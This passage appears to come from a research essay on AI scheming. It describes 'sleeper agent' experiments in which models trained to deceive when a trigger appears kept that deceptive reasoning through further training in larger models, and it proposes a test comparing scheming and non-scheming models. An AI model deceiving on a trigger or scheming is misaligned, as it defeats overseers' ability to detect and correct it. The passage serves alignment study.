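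Hubinger cites his own group's experiments on "sleeper agents", models trained to deceive when they see a trigger. Further training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones, which suggests that training doesn't eliminate deceptive reasoning just because it is complex. But *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) points out that planting the behaviour through demonstrations can't show whether it would arise without them. A more direct test of the simplicity argument would compare the weight norms and stability of a scheming and a non-scheming model that behave the same in training, then continue training both to see whether either turns into the other.
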